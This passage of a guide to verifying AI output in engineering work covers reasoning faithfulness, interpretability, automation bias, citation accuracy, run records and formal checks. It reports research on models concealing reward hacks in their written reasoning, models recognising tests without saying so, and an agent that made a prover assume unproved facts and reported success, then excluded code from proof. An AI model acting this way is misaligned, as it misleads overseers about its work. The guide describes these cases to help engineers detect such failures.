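| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |

DeepSeek R1's rate was 39% in one study and 95.5% in the other. Different counting methods probably explain part of this gap. The rates in the table come from a keyword search, which counts any mention of the hint, even if the model does not admit that the hint changed its answer. *Lie to Me* also used two automatic graders, which gave overall faithfulness scores of 69.7% and 82.6%. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows how the study defined faithfulness.

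The difference between the working text and the answer is more consistent. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which also counted keywords, found that the hint appeared in 87.8% of the models' working texts but only 32.8% of their answers. The hint appeared only in the working text in more than half of the cases where it had changed the answer. An engineer who reads only the answer can therefore miss the real reason for a recommendation. She should read the working text if the tool shows it, although many commercial assistants show only a summary.

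Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. These shortcuts, known as reward hacks, earn a good grade without properly doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

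*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from the Gemini 4 Argon safety card. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention them less. The run with the penalty was small and did not produce a model that Google released, so the percentages do not describe Gemini 4. But a customer cannot tell from a tidy explanation whether the model that wrote it was trained under similar pressure.

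### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model from its internal calculations instead of the text it produces. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to describe the mechanisms of neural networks completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) announced a shift towards work that could improve AI safety immediately or within about 18 months. A complete description has proved difficult, and the team considers its current tools too unreliable to be the main safeguard.

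Lindsey also expects written reasoning to become a less reliable guide as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already moved away from complete reverse engineering, according to Smith in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

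*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a promising method for translating a model's internal activity into text. The method trains one copy of a model to describe a list of internal numbers in words and another copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have preserved much of the information. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the GKN tests, the method revealed cases where the model treated a conversation as a test but did not mention this in its text. The training does not directly reward truthful descriptions, only accurate reconstruction, so Anthropic checked its findings with other methods.

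Some researchers are more optimistic about complete explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that earlier networks looked tangled mainly because of fixable design flaws. He calls this a working hypothesis. Even if he is right, it will not help most engineering offices soon, because customers of commercial models cannot inspect the neurons. A list of what each neuron responds to would also fall far short of a reason for choosing one beam over another.

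### Whether explanations help people catch errors

A faithful explanation has little value if people accept wrong answers anyway. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment with technical staff. Kaufman and Murali showed 86 Python programmers short functions with LLM-written assertions, some of which were wrong. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is not met. In one of the paper's examples, a function looks for two numbers in a list that are closer together than a given limit. The assertion ignored pairs of equal numbers, although these are as close as two numbers can be.

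The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the wrong ones, about the same as guessing. They were equally confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations made no overall difference. With poor explanations, the programmers were less accurate than with good ones, and more confident than with none (an average of 4.25 out of 5, up from 3.99). Most of this material was written by older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the experiment measures how people judge errors, and newer models may make errors that are harder to spot.

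In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) gave 34 developers AI recommendations to accept or reject code changes. The developers saw the recommendation alone, with review comments, or with both review comments and detailed explanations next to the code. They trusted the tool most when it gave detailed explanations, but agreed with it most often (89.22% of the time) when it gave only comments. The researchers suggest that longer explanations may prompt people to question the advice. However, the agreement rate does not show whether the developers were right to agree. The LLM also wrote the detailed explanations after making its recommendations, so the explanations could not have influenced them.

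*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports the effect of explanations separately for correct and wrong advice. Explanations raised the acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, participants corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. The overall gain came from participants accepting more correct advice, not from catching more wrong advice. Engineers whose tool is usually right could see the same improvement and wrongly conclude that explanations help them find mistakes.

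The form of an explanation can also affect how often people accept wrong advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), when the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants without AI experience who read a text explanation switched to it 73.3% of the time. Bar charts misled participants with AI experience the most, at 59.0%. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples seemed to make predictions easier to understand but were also associated with more reliance on wrong advice. An office should therefore not choose an explanation format by asking engineers which one they find clearest.

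### Automation bias and tired reviewers

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how it leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system fails to flag. The second error is harder to detect in a design office, because engineers are unlikely to question a load that is missing from the calculation.

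The evidence for automation bias is weaker for experts than for the general public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field, and similar studies that did find bias found much less of it. Some people make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both US military cadets and members of the public did this more often than they accepted wrong advice when asked to identify aircraft.

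These results are mildly encouraging for engineers, who know their field and are responsible for the outcome. But an expert in a study usually judges a few cases with full attention, while an engineer may have to review an agent's output all day. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) collected programmers' online posts about this work. One programmer wrote that reading AI-generated code for a few hours was more tiring than writing code for twice as long. Another said that reviewers "pattern-match against 'looks professional' and approve faster". These posts are opinions and cannot show how many errors reviewers miss.

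*Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment with 2,784 participants, offers firmer evidence that effort matters. Participants who had to correct the AI errors they flagged became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. An office can reduce this effect by letting reviewers reject a calculation with one click and a short note, without having to produce the right answer.

*Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* argues that people cannot inspect everything agents produce and should instead examine selected evidence, such as key decisions, assumptions and known risks. This is sensible, but the paper offers no data, and an agent that chooses what to show may leave out the assumption that caused an error. The office should decide in advance what the agent must show, for example the supports, loads, material and governing limit for every beam.

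A firm can check whether its engineers rely on a tool too much. According to *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), one sign is an acceptance rate higher than the tool's accuracy. If a tool gets 90 of 100 test cases right and engineers accept 97 of its answers, they have accepted at least seven of the ten wrong ones.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Defenders of explanations can reply that most of these experiments tested the wrong kind. *Justified or Just Convincing?* cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations rarely help because they do not let people verify the answer. An explanation that makes an answer quick to check should help more, and some experiments support this.

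*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) tested heatmaps with factory workers inspecting electronic products for defects and radiologists looking for lung lesions in X-rays. The heatmaps marked the parts of the image that had led to the AI's verdict. Factory workers who saw them did 7.7 percentage points better than those who saw only the verdict, and radiologists did 4.7 points better. The factory workers could check the marked spot for a defect themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result for text. In its fact-checking experiment, explanations built on extracted evidence did not increase reliance on wrong advice.

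A picture does not help by itself, though. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even experts in knowledge graphs (diagrams of linked facts) trusted wrong LLM outputs too much when helpful-looking visualisations accompanied them. The heatmaps worked because the inspectors could compare them with the product. A stress engineer cannot check a coloured map of a surrogate's attributions by looking at a drawing, because stress is not visible there. She would need a solver result or a hand calculation.

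A tool might explain its recommendation for the beam with the sentence "This section offers an excellent balance of stiffness, weight and economy", which contains nothing that an engineer could prove wrong. It could instead give the values behind the recommendation: "Simple supports, span 6 m, load 10 kN/m, I = 8,000 cm⁴; calculated sag 10.0 mm, limit 16.7 mm." This is less pleasant to read, but she can check it in a minute with a calculator and will notice a wrong support or load as she reads.

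Even a good explanation of this kind covers only what the tool considered, so it won't reveal a requirement the tool overlooked. At GKN, the agent's final report could have explained every step correctly and still left out the 4% correction to the forces. The engineer has to compare the explanation with her own list of requirements.

### Changing an input to test an explanation

An engineer can test an explanation by changing an input it presents as decisive and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Suppose an assistant recommends an IPE 270, a standard European steel beam, for the 6 m span, and explains that the beam is strong enough and that the sag limit of 1/360 of the span determined its size.

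1. Save the original request and write down which input the explanation presents as decisive. Here it is the sag limit.
2. Predict the effect of a change before running it. With a limit of one 200th of the span, the required second moment of area falls from about 4,800 to 2,700 cm⁴. An IPE 220, with about 2,770 cm⁴, would then be stiff enough.
3. Change only that input and run the tool again in a new conversation. A surrogate needs one run with each value, but an LLM needs perhaps ten, because its answer may vary anyway.
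4. Restore the input and change something that should not matter, such as the project name or an old drawing in the folder. The recommendation should stay the same.
5. Repeat the test on several different tasks before relying on the tool's explanations in general.

If the assistant still recommends the IPE 270 in step 3, the engineer should first check whether another requirement now controls the size. Bending strength does not, provided that the floor keeps the beam from buckling sideways, because the stress in an IPE 220 under this load would be only about 180 MPa. The sag limit was therefore probably not the real reason for the choice. If adding an old drawing of an IPE 300 to the folder changes the recommendation to an IPE 300, the assistant more likely based its choice on the drawings in the folder.

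Passing the test shows only that a tool's explanation matches its behaviour. The assistant may have chosen the beam to meet a deflection limit of 1/360 of the span, as it said, when the project specification requires 1/500 because the beam supports a brittle partition. The explanation would be faithful but the beam would be too small. The engineer could find the mistake by comparing the stated limit with the specification.

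## Tracing a result to its sources

An engineer checking a stated deflection limit against the specification has to know where the limit came from. Many AI tools show citations, links or a history of the calculation. These may show which document supports a statement, which data and tool versions produced a number, or who approved it.

A tool can help answer one of these three questions well but not the others. An assistant that links to the right clause on deflection may keep no record of the program that calculated the deflection, and a complete calculation log may not record anyone's approval. Even with all three answers, the result can be wrong, for example because a steel table lists a wrong section property, but the trail shows the engineer which table to check.

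Facts without a source need particular care because models often guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses on questions that it cannot answer correctly. In November 2026 it reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October it had reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The rate does not measure how many questions a model gets right. An engineer usually cannot recognize a guess by its wording, so she has to check an unsourced yield strength or load factor whichever model supplied it.

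### How a tool finds and cites a clause

AI tools usually give an answer a source by retrieving material from a document library. *GEMS-RAG* (Azad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for the US Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, the national standard for road signs, signals and markings. For text, the system works in six steps.

1. A program splits the standard into 5,705 short passages. It labels each with its section number and its force: mandatory, guidance, optional or explanatory.
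2. When a user asks a question, one search ranks the passages by similarity of meaning and another by matching terms.
3. The program combines the two rankings and favours mandatory text and sections close to any that the user named.
4. A further model reads the best candidates together with the question and ranks them again.
5. The LLM receives the question and the top passages with their labels, and writes an answer that cites section numbers.
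6. The program looks up every cited section, figure and table in its index and rejects any that do not exist.

The combined score in step 3 rests on a simple formula:

score = 1 / (κ + rank by meaning) + 1 / (κ + rank by terms)

The constant κ keeps a passage from winning only because it ranks first in one list. *The Revision Is the Evidence* (Dong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets κ to 60 in a similar system for mobile network standards. With that value, a passage ranked third in both lists scores 0.0317, while one ranked first in one list and tenth in the other scores 0.0307.

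Only step 6 checks the citation, and it confirms only that the cited section exists. None of these steps guarantees that the section supports the sentence that cites it.

### Where citations fail

A citation to a clause that does not exist is the easiest error to catch, provided that the index is complete. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) re-examined a finding that 13–21% of the legal citations in a test were invented. One citation, to Article 393 of a housing code that ends at Article 193, was indeed invented, but Article 210 of the labour code was real and was only missing from the original index. A check against a fuller index found that at most a fraction of a percent of the citations were invented. An engineering office that forgets to load a national annex will get the same false alarms, and its engineers will soon ignore them.

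Superseded text is harder to detect because the old clause is real and often has the same number as the new one. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) gives the example of a station whose 2020 contract called for Grade 25 concrete. Later amendments raised this to Grade 40 for the station box but allowed Grade 30 for separate retaining walls. An ordinary search returns the contract and both amendments because all three match the question. Sorting them by date does not always help because publication dates and effective dates can differ (*Controlling Authority Retrieval*, 2026).

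Dong and colleagues use a stricter rule. A clause version is current if it belongs to the release of the standard that the question concerns and the date asked about falls between the version's publication and its replacement's. They tested 300 revised clauses by asking about each one as of the day before and the day after the new version came out. Their system, which records which version replaced which, cited the correct version for both dates for 96.3% of the clauses. A much larger model that read the same kind of history as plain text did so for 84.3%.

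A tool can also apply a new rule too early. In a small test on building regulations, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) found that a retrieval system presented a future rule as already in force for one in five questions about dates. In one version of the test, the answer cited the correct 2026 booklet but left out the date the rule would take effect.

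For old structures and contracts, the current version of a standard or law may be the wrong one to use. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 13 models on past Thai court cases, giving them the correct sections of law either as they stood at the time or as they stand now. In one case from 2014, a woman claimed a social security payment after her sister's death. Siblings became eligible only in 2015, so a model given the current text decided in her favour, against the court. Where an amendment had changed the relevant rule, using the current text lowered the answers' average score by 0.45 points out of 10, but the score for citing the right sections fell by only 0.04 out of 1. Checking section numbers would therefore miss most of the loss in answer quality. Engineers could make the same mistake when working out why a bridge from the 1990s has the dimensions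 it does.

A cited clause may be real and current but still not support the claim. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) graded 5,140 citations by 15 models. Only 1.6% referred to a rule that does not exist, while 45.2% referred to a real rule that did not support the statement. Looking up the clause number would have caught only the 1.6%, so the engineer or a separate checking program has to compare the text of the clause with the claim.

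When an answer omits something, there is no citation to check. Azad and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 lost most of its marks for missing definitions, exceptions, quantities, thresholds or citations, rather than for wrong conclusions. On questions that needed only text, correctness averaged 93.5%, but only 75% of the answers earned full marks. The search causes some omissions. For 12–13% of the questions, none of the five highest-ranked passages was relevant, and a model can't cite an exception that the search didn't retrieve. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of Korean fire safety regulations, found that models with incomplete context often gave unsupported answers instead of declining to answer.

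Readers can't be relied on to notice invented details in an LLM's references. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts who questioned an LLM about research papers rarely noticed such details, for example a citation to page 13 of a ten-page article. One expert caught an error only because it was in their own name.

### Measured accuracy

The results on technical standards and legal texts from 2026 vary widely.

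| Study | Material and models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Azad and colleagues | US traffic standard, with retrieval; Claude Fable 5 | Citation scores of 92–97%, depending on the type of evidence; full marks on 80% of 150 questions |
| Dong and colleagues | Mobile network standards, with retrieval; a small open model | Cited text supported the claim in 61% of cases with ordinary retrieval, 69% with an instruction to cite and 84% with the version history |
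| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | Colombian law; 15 models | 53% of citations correct on average, from 23% for the weakest model to 90% for GPT-5.4 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Hong Kong fire safety code; five older model configurations | Experts rated the accuracy of open answers at 57–66 out of 100 |

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*, asked models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 about Hong Kong's fire safety code without putting its text in the prompt. Practising architects and fire engineers rated each answer as a whole, not just its citations. An answer that cited a real but irrelevant clause got 80 points, one that left out critical information got 60, and one with invented content got 30. This scoring is lenient for design work, where every input needs a reference and an input with the wrong clause can't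 be traced to its source. The experts disagreed strongly on 32 of the 100 questions, so some of the difficulty lies in the code itself. The study dropped those questions. The experts also rated every model higher for clarity than for accuracy.

The traffic standard test is the best guide to what an office can expect now, because it combines a technical standard, retrieval and a strong model. An LLM, GPT-5.6, graded most of the answers and helped to build the test, so the percentages could be somewhat too high or too low. Still, a strong model with the right standard in its library will probably cite the right section most of the time. Checking the edition and the exceptions is then a better use of the engineer's time than checking whether the clause exists.

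### What a run record must hold

Citations support statements, but to trace a number, the office needs a record of the run that produced it. The record for the 6 m beam from the earlier examples might look like this.

| Item | Content for the beam |
|---|---|
| Request | The engineer's question and the application's own instructions |
| Model | Name, dated version if there is one, and settings |
| Sources | The passages that the model received, with document, edition and clause |
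| Inputs | Span 6 m, load 10 kN/m, I = 8,000 cm⁴ and so on, each with its unit and origin |
| Generated code | The script that converted the floor load into a beam load |
| Tool calls | The beam tool's version, its inputs, its output of 10.0 mm and any error messages |
| Checksums and times | A checksum for every file and a time for every step |
| Edits | The engineer's change of the beam spacing from 3.0 to 2.5 m, with the reason |
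| Sign-off | Who did the work, who checked it, who approved it, and which version they saw |

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues recommend storing generated scripts next to their inputs and outputs, so that an engineer can read and run them without the agent. The application should write the record during the run, because a summary that the model writes afterwards is only another explanation and may not match what happened. A full record also lets engineers replay the run.

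Generated code can include references to the requirements it implements. In *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* (2026), an LLM labelled its code with requirement numbers, and a script flagged any number that was not in the specification. In 15 of 20 tasks with Claude, the script found every invented requirement. In four others it found only 20–67%, because some invented features had no number. An office that uses this method should therefore also list the lines without a reference. Including requirement numbers did not affect whether the code passed its tests.

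### Linking the pieces with W3C PROV

A folder of logs holds the facts but not the connections between them. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published PROV, a common vocabulary for describing such connections. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file, a number or one edition of a standard. An activity is something that happens over a period of time, such as a calculation. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity, so the term covers both an LLM agent and the engineer who uses it.

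Standard relations connect them. In the beam example, the calculation *used* the load, the span and the section property. The sag *was generated by* the calculation, which *was associated with* the assistant, and the assistant *acted on behalf of* the engineer. PROV has no special relation for approval, so the office would record the check as a separate activity associated with the checker. That activity would use the calculation report and generate a signed version.

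Engineers can follow these links back from the sag to the steel table, or forward from the table to every result that depends on it. An office needs the forward search when a vendor admits to wrong section properties, as Dlubal did in 2025. PROV does not specify how much detail to record. If an office records "project folder" as a single entity, it will not be able to tell which of two load files the tool used.

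### Content hashing and a floating wind turbine

A checksum shows whether a file has changed. SHA-256, a common type, turns a file of any length into a number, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one digit of a load in the file produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same number. A content-hashed record lists the checksums of all its files in a manifest, so an auditor can recalculate them and check that they match. They will still match if a load was wrong when the record was made.

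In *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) used such a record for the floating foundation of a 20 MW offshore wind turbine. An LLM decided which step to run next, while conventional programs optimised the shape, calculated the stresses and simulated the wind and waves. The system kept event logs, the solvers' input files and SHA-256 manifests. The team submitted its highest-scoring design to the China Classification Society, which reviews offshore structures, for Approval in Principle. This is an independent assessment of whether a concept is feasible and complies with the rules.

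The Society's experts sent three rounds of questions, first about the design basis and stability, then about strength and fatigue, and finally about the moorings and extreme conditions. The team could trace each question to the calculation step that had produced the disputed output, and the Society granted the approval. The design used 8.1% less steel than an existing human design for the same turbine size.

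This is good evidence that a detailed record is practical on a large project. Yu and colleagues say the record substantially sped up their replies, but they give no times and no comparison with a review that lacked one. The team revised the design during the review, so a manifest of the first submission would not cover the version the Society approved. Each revision needs its own manifest, linked to the previous one. The approval applies only to the concept and does not replace a review of the detailed design.

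The record does not make the whole process repeatable. The solvers return the same results for the same inputs, but the LLM may choose different steps in another run and produce a different foundation design. For submissions to regulators, Yu and colleagues recommend running the process with several seeds and freezing the set of tools. They also hold that the engineer who submits the design remains accountable for it.

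Anyone who can alter a file can usually write a new manifest to match, so a second party should keep a signed copy. Alternatively, each log entry can include the checksum of the previous one. Changing an old entry then breaks its link to the next, so a forger would have to rewrite the rest of the log.

### Tracing a sag of 10 mm

Suppose an assistant's report for the 6 m beam contains the line "Sag 10.0 mm, limit 16.7 mm, passes" and cites clause 5.2 of the client's design standard. The engineer follows the links.

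1. The sag came from the office's beam tool, in its current version, with simple supports and a load of 10 kN/m.
2. The second moment of area of 8,000 cm⁴ came from the steel manufacturer's current table, and the values match.
3. The load came from a generated script, which multiplied a floor load of 4.0 kN/m² by the beam spacing of 2.5 m. The spacing agrees with the drawing. The floor load came from clause 3.1 of the client's standard.
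4. The limit of one 360th of the span came from clause 5.2 of the same standard.
5. Both passages came from the 2021 edition, but the contract requires the 2025 edition.

The clause numbers are the same in both editions, so a lookup by number found nothing wrong. But the 2025 edition raises the floor load to 5.0 kN/m² and tightens the limit to 1/500 of the span.

| Edition used | Load | Sag | Limit | Result |
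|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 for both clauses | 10 kN/m | 10.0 mm | 16.7 mm | Passes |
| 2025 for the limit only | 10 kN/m | 10.0 mm | 12.0 mm | Passes |
| 2025 for the load only | 12.5 kN/m | 12.6 mm | 16.7 mm | Passes |
| 2025 for both clauses | 12.5 kN/m | 12.6 mm | 12.0 mm | Fails |

The report cited only clause 5.2, and if the engineer had corrected only that clause, the beam would still have passed. She found the failure because she also traced the load. The beam now needs a second moment of area of about 8,400 cm⁴. If the contract had specified the 2021 edition, the original result would have been right, so the tool needs a record of the contract's edition as well as the newest one.

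The engineer should keep the old calculation and record the correction separately. In *Symposium* (2026), a specification for records shared between AI research agents, a correction is a new record that names the one it replaces and gives the reason. The old record stays because other people may have relied on it. She can then search forward from the 2021 edition for other beams with the same problem.

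### What to show first

Few engineers will open a log for every beam, so the first screen should contain what they need to decide whether to look further. For the beam, it should show the sag and the limit with their units, the supports and load, the text of the governing clause, the edition and its status for this project, and the name of the approver. A warning should appear if an input has no source or anything has changed since the approval. The engineer would have found the problem in seconds if the first screen had shown "2021 edition; contract requires 2025". Prompts, scripts, solver logs, checksums and the full PROV graph can stay one click away.

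The program should take the edition and its dates from the document's own record, not from the LLM. That would have prevented the error with the 2026 booklet. Labels also need to be exact. A green tick marked "verified" does not show whether the tool has checked "clause exists" or "clause text supports this statement".

A citation should also point to the text that supplied the value. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* (Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that compares designs with fixed limits, such as 1/250 of the span for a simply supported beam. When certain checks fail, the tool searches the Chinese concrete and steel codes and adds a clause number and an excerpt to the report. The engineer can look up that clause, but the search runs after the check, so it may find a clause other than the one the limit came from. GeoMCP's method cards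 avoid this problem by storing the source with the equation.

### Confidentiality and storage

A complete record is also a second copy of the client's confidential data, because the logs repeat any drawings, loads and contract terms in the prompts. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues advise companies to apply the same data-sharing rules to an external logging service as to an externally hosted model, including export controls and data protection law. A server on the company's premises gives more control but costs more to run. The office should also restrict which documents each search covers, or an assistant may cite one client's specification in another client's report. Before loading a standard into the library, the office needs to check that the standard's licence allows this.

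An office can share proof that its records are unchanged without sharing their content. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes a log that holds only checksums, linked in a chain. The whole security system around the log added less than 0.02% overhead in tests with 5 to 20 agents. The office still has to keep the original files, because nobody can reconstruct a calculation from its checksum. A plain checksum also does not hide a value that is easy to guess. Someone who knows that a file contains only a load between 1 and 20 kN/m can calculate the checksum for every likely value and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the file before calculating its checksum prevents this, as long as that number stays secret.

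Text takes up little space. If an agent run produces 2 MB of prompts, replies and scripts, 10,000 runs need 20 GB. Simulation results are much larger. At 5 GB per load case, an analysis with 100 load cases needs 500 GB. The office can store each file under its checksum, so that 200 runs with the same 2 GB mesh share one copy instead of taking up 400 GB. It can also delete bulky results and keep the inputs, key values and checksums, but only if it can still run the old version of the solver to regenerate the deleted results when someone asks for them.

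Checking versions is cheap by comparison. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, an answer that used the version history cost $0.0041, compared with $0.0033 for ordinary retrieval. Preparing the history of almost 200,000 change records took 86 hours of GPU time. Standards bodies in construction rarely publish such records in machine-readable form, so an office would have to enter the editions and their dates by hand. For the few dozen standards that most offices use, this would probably take a few days, plus an update for each new edition.

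## Checking a single result independently

A calculation with perfect sources can still be wrong, so an engineer also needs a way to test the number itself. With a better test, she can use a less reliable tool. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes how an LLM can serve as a "tireless, fallible generator of candidates" if a rigorous checker that contains no AI accepts or rejects each one.

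The checker must reject wrong answers, including those the generator is most likely to produce. *Grading the Graders* (2026) therefore counts a check as independent only if its errors are uncorrelated with those of the system it checks. By this definition, a second LLM is external but not independent. A physical measurement or the output of a program that has been run qualifies.

### Proofs that a computer checks

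The strongest checkers are those for mathematical proofs. Mathematicians use the programming language Lean to write a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, whoever or whatever wrote it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind-led collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean. OpenAI used a statement from this collection, with only technical changes, for its proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. A reader who trusts the kernel needs to understand only the statement and the definitions it uses, not the proof.

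The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Contributors to the collection have fixed 291 statements that did not match the intended meaning. In at least 83% of these cases, the original text was clear and the error was made in translating it. In the others, the text left out a condition or was wrong. To find such errors, the contributors prove simple facts that should follow from each new definition. They also run automated provers on the whole collection, and the resulting proofs and disproofs mostly expose wrong statements.

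LLMs may not notice that a statement is false. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project that formalised part of statistical learning theory, three false statements survived several rounds of review by the AI. The agent kept failing to complete the proofs and proposed ever larger rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples. The paper recommends rereading the statement whenever attempts to prove it keep failing.

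Programmers can prove properties of software in a similar way. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software, about 78,000 lines of code, that AI agents mostly wrote. An automatic prover established 49,280 facts about it, for example that a calculation never overflows. For many modules the proofs covered only such run-time errors, and other defects remained. One routine packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest version of an encryption scheme. Published test values for the larger versions exposed the error. Another routine swapped two fields when it derived encryption keys. Nobody had specified the order of the fields, so every proof succeeded. The fault appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, which was written independently.

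When the agent could not prove some facts, it inserted commands that made the prover assume them, and then reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded parts of the code from proof instead. A human reviewer has to check for such workarounds, because a proof report looks the same whether a fact was proved or assumed.

### Controllers and chips

Engineers have used formal verification on control systems for years, without LLMs. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego et al., 2025) describes its use on the system that keeps people out of radiation areas at GSI, a German particle accelerator centre. The program runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads switches and sensors and operates locks and alarms. The program has too many possible configurations to test them all. Just 40 on/off settings would give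 about a trillion configurations, which would take 35 years to test at a thousand a second.

A model checker avoids this by translating the program into a mathematical model of its states and the transitions between them. It then searches for a reachable state that breaks a requirement, such as a door that unlocks while the beam is on. If the search is complete and finds no such state, the requirement holds for every sequence of inputs in the model.

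Engineers at GSI wrote the requirements, one team at CERN wrote the program and another verified it. They found discrepancies and corrected them until the program matched the formal requirements. This result does not establish that the requirements are complete or that a door switch works. It also depends on models of some of the manufacturer's functions, whose code is secret. The verification team built these models from documentation and simulations, so a model could be wrong for a situation nobody simulated.

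Chip designers prove assertions, which are precise statements about a circuit's signals. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) explains that such a proof covers all states and inputs the formal model allows. Some proofs are bounded, meaning they cover only a limited number of clock cycles. An assertion can also be vacuous. For example, "If data arrives while the buffer is full, the chip raises an error" is true of any chip if the model assumes that data never arrives while the buffer is full. *AssertLLM2* (2026) warns that LLM-written assertions can be provable but trivial or weak.

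*Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) describes a method that plants faults in a circuit and rejects assertions that give the same result for the faulty version and the correct one. An engineering office can test its own checks in the same way, by changing a support or a load and seeing which checks detect the change.

### The order of checks

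Few engineering results have a complete specification. Nobody can write "this bridge is safe" as a formal statement, so engineers combine several partial checks. Suppose an agent analyses an IPE 300 steel beam that rests on two simple supports 6 m apart and carries a load of 10 kN/m.

1. **Inputs and units.** The engineer compares the span, load, section, material and supports in the input file with the drawing. Comparing them with the request she typed would miss an error in the request.
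2. **Equilibrium.** The supports have to carry the whole load, so the reactions must total 60 kN, with 30 kN at each end. A total of 62.5 kN probably means that the program has added the beam's own weight.
3. **Hand solution.** The largest bending moment is wL²/8, or 45 kNm. With a second moment of area of 8,356 cm⁴, the usual formula gives a deflection of 9.6 mm.
4. **Limiting cases.** With no load, the deflection must be zero, and with twice the span it must be 16 times as large. Limits also help where no formula fits. If the real connections are partly stiff, the deflection must lie between 1.9 mm for rigid ends and 9.6 mm for ends that rotate freely.
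5. **Convergence.** She refines the mesh until the result stops changing. This shows how accurately the program has solved its model, whether or not it is the right model.
6. **Second tool.** She builds the model again from the drawing in another program. The answers need not match exactly. A program that includes shear deformation will give about 9.8 mm.
7. **Code limits.** She compares the deflection with the limit of 16.7 mm, and the stresses and stability with the design code.

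The quick checks come first because they can save the work of the later ones. The check against code limits comes last because it is pointless if the result is wrong. For a single beam, the first three checks take a few minutes, and a second program is worth using only if the consequences of an error or the complexity of the problem justify it.

Now suppose the agent has fixed both ends by mistake.

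| Check | Correct model | Both ends fixed | Exposes the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the reactions | 60 kN | 60 kN | No |
| Twice the span | 16 times the deflection | 16 times the deflection | No |
| Finer mesh | Settles at 9.6 mm | Settles at 1.9 mm | No |
| Second program, same input file | 9.6 mm | 1.9 mm | No |
| Deflection limit of 16.7 mm | Passes | Passes | No |
| Moment at the supports | 0 | 30 kNm | Yes |
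| Deflection by hand | 9.6 mm, agrees | 1.9 mm, a fifth of the hand value | Yes |

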